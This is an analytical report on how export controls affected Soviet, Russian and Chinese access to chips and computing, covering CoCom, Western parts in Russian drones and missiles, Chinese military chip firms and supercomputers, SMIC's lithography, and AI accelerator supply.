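Estimates of the Soviet lag ranged from three years to ten or more, depending on the technology. American intelligence agencies judged in 1983 that the technology available for future Soviet weapons was about five years behind the West's, according to the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*. *The Soviet Lag in High-Tech Defense*, a Fortune article by Gannes (1985), gave the same figure for chip design. The National Academies panel estimated five to ten years for most technology with both civilian and military uses. The CIA put the American lead at three years for memory devices and ten or more for software.

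The number of transistors on a leading chip doubled about every two years, so a country five years behind had chips with about a sixth as many transistors, and one ten years behind had about a thirtieth as many.

Officials and outside experts disagreed about whether the Soviets were catching up. The white paper that Gates circulated said they were narrowing the gap in nearly every key technology, particularly microelectronics, but it was written to alert Western companies and governments to Soviet collection of Western technology. The National Academies panel, which reviewed the intelligence two years later, saw no sign that the gap was closing.

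### What the lag cost, and what it did not prevent

NATO wanted accurate weapons to offset the larger number of Soviet tanks, and their accuracy depended partly on chips. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet general staff, warned in 1984 that Western technology could raise the striking power of conventional weapons at least tenfold. Gannes reported that new American radar processors would detect and target enemy fighters twice as fast as Soviet ones. These were forecasts for a war that never happened, and some of the weapons did not exist yet. Cheap countermeasures might have defeated others. Jonathan Alford of the International Institute for Strategic Studies told Gannes that "all you need is smoke" to foil a laser-guided missile.

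The shortage of fast computers was easier to measure. The Soviet Union had made no more than a few hundred machines that could handle over a million instructions a second, while the United States had thousands. It had nothing in production to match American supercomputers, which could handle 100 million. Soviet engineers began copying IBM's System/360 in 1967 and did not show most of their models until 1973, taking longer than IBM had taken to develop the original. Fast computing mattered in submarine warfare, for example, where the Americans were already better at picking out a faint engine from the noise of waves, sea creatures and merchant ships.

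Soviet electronics were also unreliable. Long-range cruise missiles needed onboard computers with large memories for navigation, and according to the white paper, Soviet engineers had a history of trouble with such computers. The Military-Industrial Commission gave its highest priority to obtaining Western samples of the parts.

But Gannes wrote that most Western analysts thought Soviet nuclear missiles were about as powerful and accurate as American ones, and that neither side led in tanks or surface-to-air missiles. The National Academies panel found that Soviet weapons in service were as modern as the West's in many categories, although the West generally kept its lead in the most advanced systems.

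A country could be five years behind in chips but much less behind in weapons for several reasons. Soviet weapons designers got the best domestic chips first and used them while they were still prototypes. American designers usually waited for full production, and their weapons often contained older chips than civilian customers could buy. Soviet spies also stole documents on the F-18's radar, which Moscow estimated saved five years of development. The panel considered espionage the most valuable channel for obtaining Western technology, and export controls do little to stop it.

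### How much of the lag was CoCom's doing

ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes". The Soviet lag in chips and computers was real, but much of it had domestic causes. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* blamed feuding ministries, poor customer support and officials' fear that computers would loosen their control of information. Soviet chipmakers also had no large civilian market to pay for better factories. Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US* recounts that the military was always the main customer of Zelenograd, the closed city where the Soviet Union concentrated its chip industry.

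The National Academies panel doubted that even an influx of Western technology would narrow the gap much. But the Soviet commission met only about a third of its collection requests each year, a sign, according to the white paper, that controls and counter-intelligence had some effect. Cappiello (2010) argued in *Minding the Gap*, a history thesis on the 1960s, that Soviet technology policy changed as Western controls changed. CoCom probably made an existing lag harder to close.

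China has much of what the Soviet Union lacked, including an enormous civilian electronics industry. SMIC was selling 7 nm chips in 2022 without the most advanced lithography machines, according to AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). The Soviet record is therefore a poor guide to how far China will fall behind, but a better one to how a lag affects an arsenal. The Soviet lag did the most damage where weapons or their designers needed a lot of computing, and BIS made computing its main concern in 2022.

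### Inside Russian missiles and drones

Investigators in Ukraine have had a large supply of wrecked weapons to take apart, which nobody has for China. In August 2022 Byrne, Somerville and colleagues described 27 Russian systems, including cruise missiles, communications equipment and electronic-warfare complexes, in *Silicon Lifeline*, a study for the British think tank RUSI. They identified at least 450 different foreign-made components, of which 317, or 70 percent, appeared to come from American companies (Euromaidan Press, *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine*, 2022). Analog Devices and Texas Instruments had made nearly a quarter of the Western parts (HeraldLIVE, *Russian weapons in Ukraine are powered by hundreds of Western parts*, 2022).

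RUSI's *Russian weapons in Ukraine powered by hundreds of Western parts, report says* (2022) noted that many of the parts also go into household goods such as microwave ovens, and that export controls did not cover those parts at the time. The parts vary widely in age. The BBC's *Tighter export controls on electronics could hamper Russia's war effort* includes a photograph of a circuit board from a 9M727 cruise missile with a Texas Instruments chip dated 1988. YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026), published in late November, reported that a Geran-4 attack drone shot down near Kyiv contained American chips dated March 2026. Those chips were less than nine months old when the drone was shot down, so Russia isn't relying only on old stock.

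The number of foreign parts identified in Russian weapons has grown as investigators have opened more of them. By December 2023, a Ukrainian government database listed nearly 2,500 foreign parts, almost three-quarters of them from American producers (Fornusek, *Most of 2,500 foreign components Ukraine found in Russian weapons*, 2023). By early August 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence agency had identified 5,816 in 202 weapons systems (TechRadar, *Ukraine claims it found over 5,000 foreign-made components*, 2026). The US share seems to be lower in some newer drones. American companies made about half the components in the jet-powered Geran-3, according to DroneXL (2026).

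These samples are not random, because investigators see only the parts that survive a crash with readable markings. A count of different parts also doesn't show which ones a weapon could do without. The American share refers to the parts' brand. In *How Russia Continues To Import Components For Its Military Production*, Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2024) at the Kyiv School of Economics found that most of the Western-brand parts came from factories outside the brands' home countries and reached Russia through distributors in places such as China, Hong Kong and Turkey.

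### What the controls did to imports and output

In 2022, Jake Sullivan and others claimed that export controls could weaken Russia on the battlefield. That summer, Byrne and colleagues concluded that the right policies could make the decline in Russia's military capability permanent.

Bilousova and colleagues used records of individual transactions to measure Russia's imports in the first ten months of 2023. Imports of "battlefield goods", the items that Ukraine's allies consider most important for weapons, had fallen sharply just after the invasion but recovered to within 10 percent of their earlier level. They were worth nearly $9 billion, according to NV's *Sanctions have had minimal impact on Moscow's ability to import arms* (2024). Imports of other critical components were down by about 29 percent.

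These figures measure spending, and smugglers charge more than ordinary distributors, so the figures may understate the effect. If Russia paid 50 percent more for each part, a 10 percent fall in spending would mean 40 percent fewer parts. The Kyiv study did not measure prices, so the fall in quantity could be anywhere from small to considerable.

However large the fall was, it did not stop Russia from making more weapons. The Kyiv researchers found that Russia had increased its capacity to produce drones and aircraft by 2023. In August 2026 it reportedly planned to build 11,000 strike drones in one month. In October, *Росія повернулася до американських мікрочипів у виробництві ракет* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site h.ua, put Russia's capacity at more than 200 missiles a month, 110 of them ballistic. These are wartime estimates from one side, and nobody knows how many weapons Russia would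 have built with free access to parts. But the estimates are hard to reconcile with Sullivan's claim.

Russia still depends on the foreign parts. According to h.ua, Russian missile makers tried to switch to domestic chips in 2025, found them inadequate and went back to American ones in 2026. A tighter embargo might therefore do real damage, but enforcement has been weak. Since January 2025, the US Commerce Department has fined six firms a total of $5.6 million over exports to Russia, according to YAC News. By comparison, about 250 Western companies whose products kept turning up in the wreckage supplied Russia with $2.9 billion of critical components in ten months of 2023.

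### Nvidia's Jetson modules

Some Russian weapons also carry a small AI computer. Nvidia sells its Jetson modules, which include the Nano and the AGX Orin, mainly to students, developers and start-ups. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* described an early case, in which a Jetson processed the Lancet-3's camera images so the drone could find and follow objects.

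Ukrainian investigators later found the newer Orin model in several weapons. The V2U drone has one and probably compares its camera's view with stored pictures of the terrain to navigate when jamming blocks satellite signals (Defence Blog, *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*). In June 2025, Ukraine's public database of weapon parts added an Orin Nano kit from a version of the Shahed drone (War & Sanctions, *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001*, 2025). Another Orin was found in the S-71, a new cruise missile (Levytska, *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile*, 2026).

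Nobody outside Russia knows how well the software works. The intelligence agency wrote only that the part in the S-71 "may indicate" the use of AI. The most striking evidence of autonomy is a Molniya drone that carried a camera and a computer but had no visible control antenna when it hit a Ukrainian facility. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* left open whether that computer was a Jetson.

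The modules are cheap and easy to resell. The one in the V2U costs $249, according to iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV*. At that price, Russia could put one in each of 11,000 drones for about $2.7 million. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it would cut off any distributor that violated the controls (*Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*). But the model in the S-71 came out a year after Nvidia closed its Russian offices in 2022, according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*. Nvidia responded that many resellers offer used Jetsons.

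The Orin's 8 nm processor is well inside the advanced range, so these drones don't prove that old chips are enough for military AI, as people sometimes claim they do. They are better evidence that a weapon can use AI without a restricted accelerator.

### From Russia to China

China's position is much stronger than Russia's. It has large foundries, and the United States lets most Chinese companies buy mature-node chips freely. Russia faces a far broader embargo, and almost all the foreign components in its missiles and drones are now on sanctions lists, according to DW. If Russia can still build thousands of drones a month, the narrower controls on China are very unlikely to stop China from doing the same. In a war over Taiwan, China could find it harder than Russia has to get any parts it still imports, because many of Russia's middlemen are in China and Hong Kong, and China has no comparable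 neighbour to buy through.

The Russian drones are weak evidence about large-scale AI. They run models that are already trained, and engineers can train a small object-recognition model on a few ordinary graphics cards. Training large models, or searching satellite images of a whole ocean every hour, would require data centres full of accelerators. The nearest precedent for a military without such data centres is the Soviet military, which was short of fast computers. Soviet engineers still built accurate nuclear missiles, but the Soviet navy was worse at finding submarines.

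## Did the controls hold back the firms that make China's military chips?

The controls held back firms that needed foreign factories or foreign processors, but apparently not the ones that supply ordinary chips for missiles, radars and aircraft. Phytium, a processor designer with military customers, lost its Taiwanese foundry in 2021. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which builds supercomputers, lost its supply of Intel accelerators in 2015. These losses seem to have delayed each of them by about two years. Companies that design mature-node chips could use Chinese foundries throughout.

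### The state institutes

China began making military chips in the 1950s and 1960s in a closed system of state institutes, factories and university laboratories. The state conglomerate China Electronics Technology Group (CETC) now runs many of those institutes and supplies chips for missiles, drones, radars and satellites. In 2002 the PLA's list of approved parts included 226 types of semiconductor from 24 chipmakers.

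In 2009, the institutes' production lines made chips at 250 to 500 nm, far behind Intel, which was selling 45 nm processors. A transistor made at 250 nm takes up about thirty times the area of one made at 45 nm. The military lines also used six-inch wafers, which have a quarter of the area of the 300 mm wafers in a modern factory. These lines were good enough for many purposes. The No. 771 Research Institute, whose production line used four-inch wafers, supplied 22 computers for Shenzhou VI, the spacecraft that carried two Chinese astronauts in 2005.

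The PLA also distrusted foreign chips. An industry insider said in 2005 that it didn't buy signal processors from Texas Instruments because it feared someone had tampered with them. China had made its first such processor in 1995, and by 2021 its defence industry was also making general processors, FPGAs and infrared imaging chips.

Imports still mattered. A 2018 Chinese market report put spending on foreign military chips at 30 billion yuan a year, then about $4.5 billion. An estimate from early 2020 put it at about 2 percent of military spending, or roughly 25 billion yuan based on that year's official budget. Both figures are more than six years old, so they give an idea of how much China had to replace, but not of how much it has replaced since.

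BIS put four CETC institutes and many of their subsidiaries on the Entity List in August 2018. Two of the institutes, the 13th and the 55th, make gallium arsenide and gallium nitride chips for radio and radar, and the other two, the 14th and the 38th, build radars. The chipmaking institutes have their own production lines, so the listing could not cut them off from a foundry, but it did make American production machines, test instruments and software harder to buy. China has since fielded hundreds of fighters whose radars need such chips by the thousand, so any shortage can't have been severe. A smaller effect, such as amplifiers that run hotter or wear out sooner than they should, would be harder for outsiders to notice.

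### Fudan and Jingjia, the mature-node designers

From 2001 the Chinese government gradually opened weapons work to companies outside the state defence industry, because civilian chip firms had better engineers and newer technology. Private firms could be certified as weapons producers from 2007, and by 2017 Xi Jinping had set up a commission, which he led, to push the policy further. The old defence institutes also turned to commercial factories. By 2005 a spin-off of the 24th Research Institute, which had made chips for Chinese space rockets, was using TSMC's 350 nm process for a satellite-navigation chip.

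In the early 2000s, half of Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics' revenue came from the PLA, which commissioned it to reverse-engineer foreign chips. Its 2002 processor, the Shenwei I, won a national defence technology award, although it was only about as capable as Intel's 80386 from 1985. The company now designs FPGAs, including some for the military, and its established models use a 28 nm process.

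The 2022 rule did no visible harm to Fudan. Its revenue rose from 2.6 billion yuan in 2021 to 3.5 billion in 2022 and was still 3.6 billion in 2024. BIS did not put the company on the Entity List until September 2025, more than twenty years after Shenwei I.

Jingjia Micro, which former NUDT engineers founded in Changsha, designs graphics chips. SMIC made them at 65 nm and later at 28 nm, and some went into military radars, drones and satellites. BIS added Jingjia to the Entity List in December 2021 and tightened the restrictions on it and 27 other listed organisations in October 2022.

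Jingjia's revenue then fell, from 1.15 billion yuan in 2022 to 0.71 billion in 2023 and 0.47 billion in 2024, when it made a loss. Weak demand explains this better than the controls do, although the fall looks like the best evidence that they hurt a maker of military chips. Revenue grew slightly in the first year after the listing, and many Chinese defence-electronics suppliers reported weak orders in 2023 and 2024, as corruption investigations disrupted PLA purchasing. Jingjia also announced in 2024 that a factory had produced the first chips of a new series, the JM11, so it had not lost access to manufacturing. The controls may also have contributed to the fall.

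The October 2022 rule covers even a 28 nm chip that SMIC makes in Shanghai for Jingjia, if SMIC uses American machines, but American officials can hardly check who receives a wafer inside China. They could punish SMIC by cutting off its equipment, though they have done this only in part. When BIS listed SMIC in December 2020, it applied a presumption of refusal only to licences for equipment needed solely to make chips at 10 nm and below. SMIC denies having military customers.

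If SMIC did turn such a customer away, other chipmakers could take the order. *A siege broken?*, from the Polish research institute OSW, uses 2023 figures to put China's share of world capacity at 27 percent for 20 to 45 nm chips and about 30 percent for 50 to 180 nm chips. Weapons need a tiny fraction of that capacity.

The Entity List makes design work harder. American companies dominate chip-design software, and a listed firm can't legally buy updates from them. That hurts a designer who wants to move to a new process much more than one who stays at 28 nm, where an old copy of the software still works.

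### Phytium and its Taiwanese foundry

Phytium was more vulnerable because its best processors came from TSMC. *China builds advanced weapons systems using American chip technology* (The Washington Post, April 2021) described a supercomputer in southwest China that simulated the heat and drag on hypersonic vehicles. Phytium had designed its processors with American software, and a Taiwanese factory had built them with American machinery. The computer belonged to the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center. A PLA major general ran the centre, according to the excerpt reproduced by the University of Colorado Boulder (2021). The centre had been on the Entity List since 1999, but Phytium had not, so Phytium could have chips made at TSMC and supply them to the centre.

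A day after the article appeared, the US government added Phytium, two other chip designers and four national supercomputing centres to its Entity List. All seven supported China's military, its modernisation or its weapons of mass destruction, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021). Suppliers now needed a licence to send them any item under US jurisdiction, and the government would refuse applications by default.

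TSMC reportedly stopped taking Phytium's orders within days of the US adding Phytium to its Entity List in April 2021, even though the rule that put nearly all advanced Taiwanese-made chips under US jurisdiction was still eighteen months away. Alchip, the Taiwanese company that prepared Phytium's designs for production, also suspended its work, although Phytium had provided 39 percent of its revenue in 2020.

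Phytium's product plans give a rough measure of the damage. Its main server processor of 2020, the S2500, used a 16 nm process. The company had announced a 7 nm successor, the S5000, for 2021 and a 5 nm chip for 2022. A processor from the S5000 series seems to have reached customers only around the end of 2023, about two years late. Phytium has not disclosed who makes it, but the manufacturer is probably SMIC. If SMIC does make it, Phytium would have had to redo much of the layout, because a design for one foundry's process does not work on another's. It would also have had to compete with Huawei for SMIC's scarce 7 nm capacity. Some of the delay may have had nothing to do with losing TSMC, since chip companies often miss their deadlines.

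The listing probably did little to slow the missiles. China had already shown the DF-17, its first operational hypersonic glide missile, at a parade in October 2019. The supercomputer also kept its processors, and a weapons laboratory can run the same simulation on a slower machine, though it takes longer. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Weapons Technology and Export Controls* (2023) called China a world leader in missile and space technology and judged that tighter controls were unlikely to affect its future innovation in those fields. That forecast is rather sweeping, but it came from a body that usually favours tougher controls.

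| Firm | On the Entity List since | Manufacturing before the listing | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CETC institutes (13th, 14th, 38th, 55th) | August 2018 | Own lines for radar chips | No visible fall in radar production |
| Phytium | April 2021 | TSMC, 16 nm | Lost TSMC; next server chip about two years late |
| Jingjia Micro | December 2021 | SMIC, 65 and 28 nm | New chips continued; revenue fell from 2023, probably for other reasons |
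| Fudan Microelectronics | September 2025 | 28 nm for established FPGAs | Steady revenue from 2022 to 2024, before the listing |

### The Intel ban of 2015

Washington had tried to restrict Chinese military computing well before it listed Phytium. NUDT's Tianhe-2, the world's fastest supercomputer from 2013 to 2016, contained 48,000 Intel Xeon Phi accelerators (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*). According to CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects*, the Commerce Department told Intel in August 2014 that it would need a licence to ship more Xeon and Xeon Phi chips for these projects. The following February, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) added NUDT and three supercomputing centres to the Entity List, citing nuclear weapons work.

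The ban disrupted an upgrade of Tianhe-2. NUDT had planned to double the supercomputer's peak speed to 110 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second) during 2015 with more of the same Intel chips, according to TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China*. NUDT designed its own accelerator instead, the Matrix-2000, and hoped to install it by 2016. In September 2017 the upgrade was only a quarter complete, and NUDT expected to finish it that November, according to HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A Will Use Proprietary Accelerator* (2017). The article drew on a visit by Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist who helps compile the TOP500 supercomputer ranking.

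The speed of the new machine follows from its parts. Each Matrix-2000 had 128 cores that performed 16 calculations per cycle at 1.2 billion cycles a second:

128 × 16 × 1.2 billion ≈ 2.46 trillion calculations a second

The 35,584 accelerators supplied about 87.5 petaflops, and the Intel central processors supplied the other 7.5. The total of 95 petaflops was 14 percent below the original plan and came about two years late.

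But NUDT had also learned to make a chip about as fast as Intel's newest Xeon Phi, which Dongarra found impressive for two years' work. NUDT said a Chinese factory had made the chip but would not reveal the process. The upgraded machine still depended on 35,584 Intel central processors, about 3,600 more than the original. NUDT may have bought the extra ones before the ban.

An institute that belongs to the PLA's 56th Research Institute built China's next record-holding supercomputer, Sunway TaihuLight, which used Chinese processors and reached 93 petaflops on the standard ranking test in June 2016. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, wrote that the ban probably did not affect its timetable, because the builders had already chosen the Chinese chip. They had used an earlier version in a smaller machine in 2011. Even so, accounts of the ban often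 treat TaihuLight as a response to it. Feldman did think the ban led China to put more effort into making such processors. TaihuLight's developers never disclosed the process node, though outside estimates usually put it at 28 nm.

TaihuLight was weaker than its ranking implied. It scored 93 petaflops on the ranking test, which measures dense arithmetic and so favors a machine with fast cores and slow memory. A second test, HPCG, accesses memory irregularly, as many physical simulations do. TaihuLight reached only 0.37 petaflops on it, or 0.3 percent of its theoretical peak. A simulation of airflow around a missile would have run much more slowly than the 93 petaflops figure suggests.

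### From TaihuLight to LineShine

The United States then listed the rest of the industry. In 2019 BIS added the supercomputer maker Sugon, three related companies including the processor designer Higon, and the institute behind TaihuLight's chips to the Entity List. BIS described Sugon, that institute and NUDT as the leaders of China's exascale work, according to Winston & Strawn's *Five Chinese Entities Involved with Supercomputers Placed on Entity List*. An exascale machine performs at least a billion billion calculations a second, or 1,000 petaflops. The April 2021 listing of Phytium also covered the supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou.

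After its listing, Higon's revenue grew to 9.2 billion yuan in 2024, four times the 2021 figure, as Chinese customers replaced Intel and AMD processors with domestic ones. The controls and China's own purchasing rules gave companies like Higon a protected market, so their sales are a poor guide to whether their chips are as good as they would have been with free access to foreign factories.

The supercomputing centre in Shenzhen now has the fastest ranked computer in the world. Its computer, LineShine, entered the TOP500 list in first place in June 2026 with 2,198 petaflops and was still first in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). El Capitan, which the United States built mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, came second with 1,809 petaflops. The 2021 notice gives the name of LineShine's builder, the Shenzhen Cloud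 Computing Center, as an alias of the listed centre. Hardware development began in 2023, after the October 2022 rule, according to Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026).

LineShine is also better balanced than TaihuLight. It is 24 times as fast on the ranking test but 59 times as fast on HPCG, where it also beats El Capitan. Its LX2 chip has 304 cores and its own high-bandwidth memory. One LX2 performs about 60 trillion calculations a second on 64-bit numbers, close to the 67 trillion of an Nvidia H100. On the 16-bit numbers common in AI, it reaches 241 trillion, a quarter of the H100's speed. Physical simulations usually need 64-bit numbers, so LineShine is much better suited to designing weapons than to training large AI models. Experts made a similar point about AI in Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026).

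No public evidence shows that LineShine is used for weapons work. Its published projects include climate forecasts, drug screening and simulations of airflow over a complete aircraft. But the aircraft simulations show that it can run the kind of aerodynamic calculations missile designers need.

The LX2's designer and manufacturer are unknown. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer, ending El Capitan's reign* suggested that SMIC made it on a 7 nm-class process, since the rules bar TSMC from making such a chip for China. This is reasonable, and SMIC has the technology. Ahmad and Wagner's *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (2026) examined a Huawei phone chip and found that SMIC's latest 7 nm process packs circuits as densely as TSMC's N6. But Huawei obtained TSMC-made chips through an intermediary after the rules had barred it from buying them,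 so the LX2 could also have been made abroad.

If SMIC did make the LX2, its older process added surprisingly little to LineShine's electricity use. LineShine performs 52 billion calculations a second per watt, compared with El Capitan's 61 billion, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). With a newer foreign process, its builders could probably have reached the same speed with less power or fewer chips. They still built the fastest ranked machine, so by 2026 the controls were no longer keeping China from supercomputers suitable for weapons simulation.

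### What the public record leaves out

Nobody outside the factory knows what share of the LX2 chips work, but this may hardly matter for a single computer, as with missiles. LineShine has 45,360 processors with two computing dies each, or 90,720 dies. If each die is close to the largest size a lithography machine can print, a wafer holds about 65. If only one die in five works, the whole computer would need about 7,000 wafers, which is about three weeks' output for a line that handles 10,000 a month.

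The machine contains about 1.5 million gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which is harder to explain because the United States restricted sales of such memory to China in December 2024. The machine's builders may have bought foreign memory before then or found a Chinese supplier.

Rankings also miss most of China's supercomputers. In June 2016 China had 167 machines on the TOP500 list and the United States had 165, according to DatacenterDynamics' *China's Sunway TaihuLight named world's most powerful computer, uses homegrown tech*. By November 2026 China had 18 and the United States 163. The list depends on voluntary entries, and Chinese owners had largely stopped submitting their machines. LineShine is China's only exascale machine on the list, but *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a materials-science paper, used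 another with 5,632 nodes. An earlier exascale machine may date from 2021. Lockwood, in *Sunway TaihuLight*, thinks TaihuLight's successor appeared that year with a newer processor, but isn't sure whether it replaced TaihuLight or was installed beside it. If weapons laboratories have their own machines, they have even less reason to report them.

The hardest effect to detect is a weapon design that never appeared or that engineers made worse. For example, a missile team choosing its electronics in 2022 might have wanted the 7 nm processor that Phytium had promised for 2021, but settled for a 16 nm chip and a seeker that copes less well with jamming. The missile would still enter service on time and look the same on parade. Foreign analysts would probably learn about the older chip only if they recovered wreckage, as investigators in Ukraine have done with Russian missiles.

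## How much did the controls cut China's supply of advanced AI chips?

By the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned perhaps half the AI compute they would have owned without the controls. The figure is rough because nobody knows how much they would have bought. Unlike missiles or a single supercomputer, AI data centres need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, so defects, memory shortages and prices matter much more. Chinese companies can get compute by buying Chinese chips, importing foreign ones under licence, buying smuggled ones, or renting time on chips abroad.

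Comparing these sources requires a common unit. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, measures chips in H100-equivalents, based on how many 8-bit operations a chip performs per second. An H200 counts as one, because it has the same processor as the H100 but more memory. An A100 counts as about a third, and a B200, from Nvidia's next generation, as about 2.5.

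### Why SMIC has to print its chips more than once

A lithography machine prints a circuit by shining light through a patterned mask onto a wafer. The light's wavelength and the lens limit how fine the pattern can be. In one exposure, the narrowest line is roughly

line width ≈ 0.28 × wavelength / numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. SMIC's best machines use deep-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm and have an aperture of 1.35. They can therefore print lines about 40 nm wide with gaps of the same width, or one line every 80 nm. The densest wiring in a 7 nm-class chip has a line about every 40 nm. SMIC has to print half of the lines and then add the rest with further exposures or extra processing.

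Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, which gives lines about 11 nm wide, so they can print that wiring in a single exposure. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, has blocked it from shipping any to China since 2019. SMIC's biggest handicap, its lack of EUV machines, therefore predates the October 2022 rule by three years and was not caused by it.

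Every extra exposure has to line up with the one before to within a few nanometres, and requires more coating, etching and cleaning. If the extra exposures add 30 steps in total and each step ruins 1 percent of the chips, about 74 percent (0.99^30) survive those steps, before any other losses. Each wafer also passes through the lithography machine several times, so a factory needs more machines for the same output.

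SMIC's newest process is still 7 nm-class, while TSMC first sold 7 nm chips in 2018 and started volume production at 2 nm in late 2025. SMIC has more room to increase output than to advance its process. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The firm called these figures conservative, but they are forecasts, and they measure wafers rather than working chips.

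Foreign machines made that expansion possible. China spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from large foreign toolmakers such as ASML, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron. Five Chinese companies already under US restrictions were among those toolmakers' top customers between 2022 and 2024. Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC sell etching, deposition and cleaning equipment to advanced factories, but trail foreign leaders in most categories.

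The gap is wider in lithography. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing a Chinese deep-ultraviolet machine from the start-up Yuliangsheng. That December, Reuters described a prototype in Shenzhen that produced extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

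### Memory is the tighter limit

SMIC could make far more accelerators than Huawei, China's leading designer of them, seems to produce. SemiAnalysis assumed that Huawei's Ascend chips would take at most 20,000 wafers a month. If each wafer held 65 very large dies and 40 percent of them worked, that many wafers would yield 520,000 good dies a month, or about 6.2 million a year. Huawei's Ascend 910C joins two dies, so those would make about 3.1 million accelerators a year, each with roughly four-fifths the computing speed of an H100.

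Estimates of actual output are far lower. On the website of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, former Trump administration official David Feith gave a range of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents from Huawei in 2026. A B300 performs about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so the range equals about 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, at most a sixth of what the wafers could produce. Phone processors take some of SMIC's capacity, and its yield may be below 40 percent, but memory is probably the main reason for the gap.

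Without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), an accelerator sits idle most of the time because data reaches it too slowly. Each 910C needs 128 gigabytes of HBM, in eight stacks, so LineShine's 1.5 million gigabytes would equip fewer than 12,000 of these chips. A stockpile can cover that amount, but it can't supply a national AI industry for long.

HBM is hard to make because manufacturers must stack thin DRAM dies and connect them through thousands of vertical wires. One bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each of eight layers has a 95 percent chance of being sound, only 66 percent of the stacks work. According to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), no Chinese company was making HBM in volume in late November 2026. Huawei was shipping memory under its own name but had not said who made it.

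Huawei doesn't appear to have enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in early December the company showed its upcoming Ascend 960DT to prospective customers and asked them to supply their own HBM. Most customers are less able to get it than Huawei is.

Huawei's engineers are also working on a different design, which they plan to present at a conference in February 2027. It has a 4,096-bit connection to the processor, twice the width of HBM4, the current standard. The extra width matters because

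bandwidth = width × speed of each connection

An HBM4 stack delivers about 2,000 gigabytes a second when each connection carries 8 billion bits a second. A stack with twice as many connections could match that with each running at half the speed, which suits a manufacturer with slower DRAM. But the manufacturer would have to make all of those tiny connections correctly, and Huawei proposes to do so by bonding five whole wafers on top of one another. Even if this works well in a laboratory, it could take years to reach a factory.

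In September, Huawei again brought its chip roadmap forward, moving up the training version of the Ascend 960 by nine months, but it admitted that supply could not keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a September estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. This could happen even if Huawei's output doesn't shrink, because Nvidia's is growing so fast. Huawei also hopes to stack layers of logic, which would give its chips the density of a finer process without EUV. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend chip of that kind in 2030, two years after Nvidia's equivalent, which will combine stacking with a 1.6 nm-class process.

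### The H200s that China could have had

For the first year, the chip controls hardly reduced Nvidia's sales to China, because the company could still legally sell versions of its chips with slower links. The October 2023 rule ended that trade. The next month, Nvidia said that China and other restricted countries had been providing 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 percent of the H100's computing speed. Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth between 2024 and April 2025, when Washington required a licence for that chip too. By Epoch AI's count, they got only about 220,000 H100-equivalents. That is around $80,000 for each, roughly three times the price of an H100. So the controls can hurt Chinese buyers even when chips reach them, because they pay more for the same computing power. The H20 does have fast memory, though,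 and runs finished models better than this comparison suggests.

Washington lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, but Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. The same thing happened on a larger scale with the much stronger H200. After a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would allow H200 sales, and BIS eased its licensing policy in January 2026. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's Hopper generation in the quarter ended 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them, without saying why or for how long.

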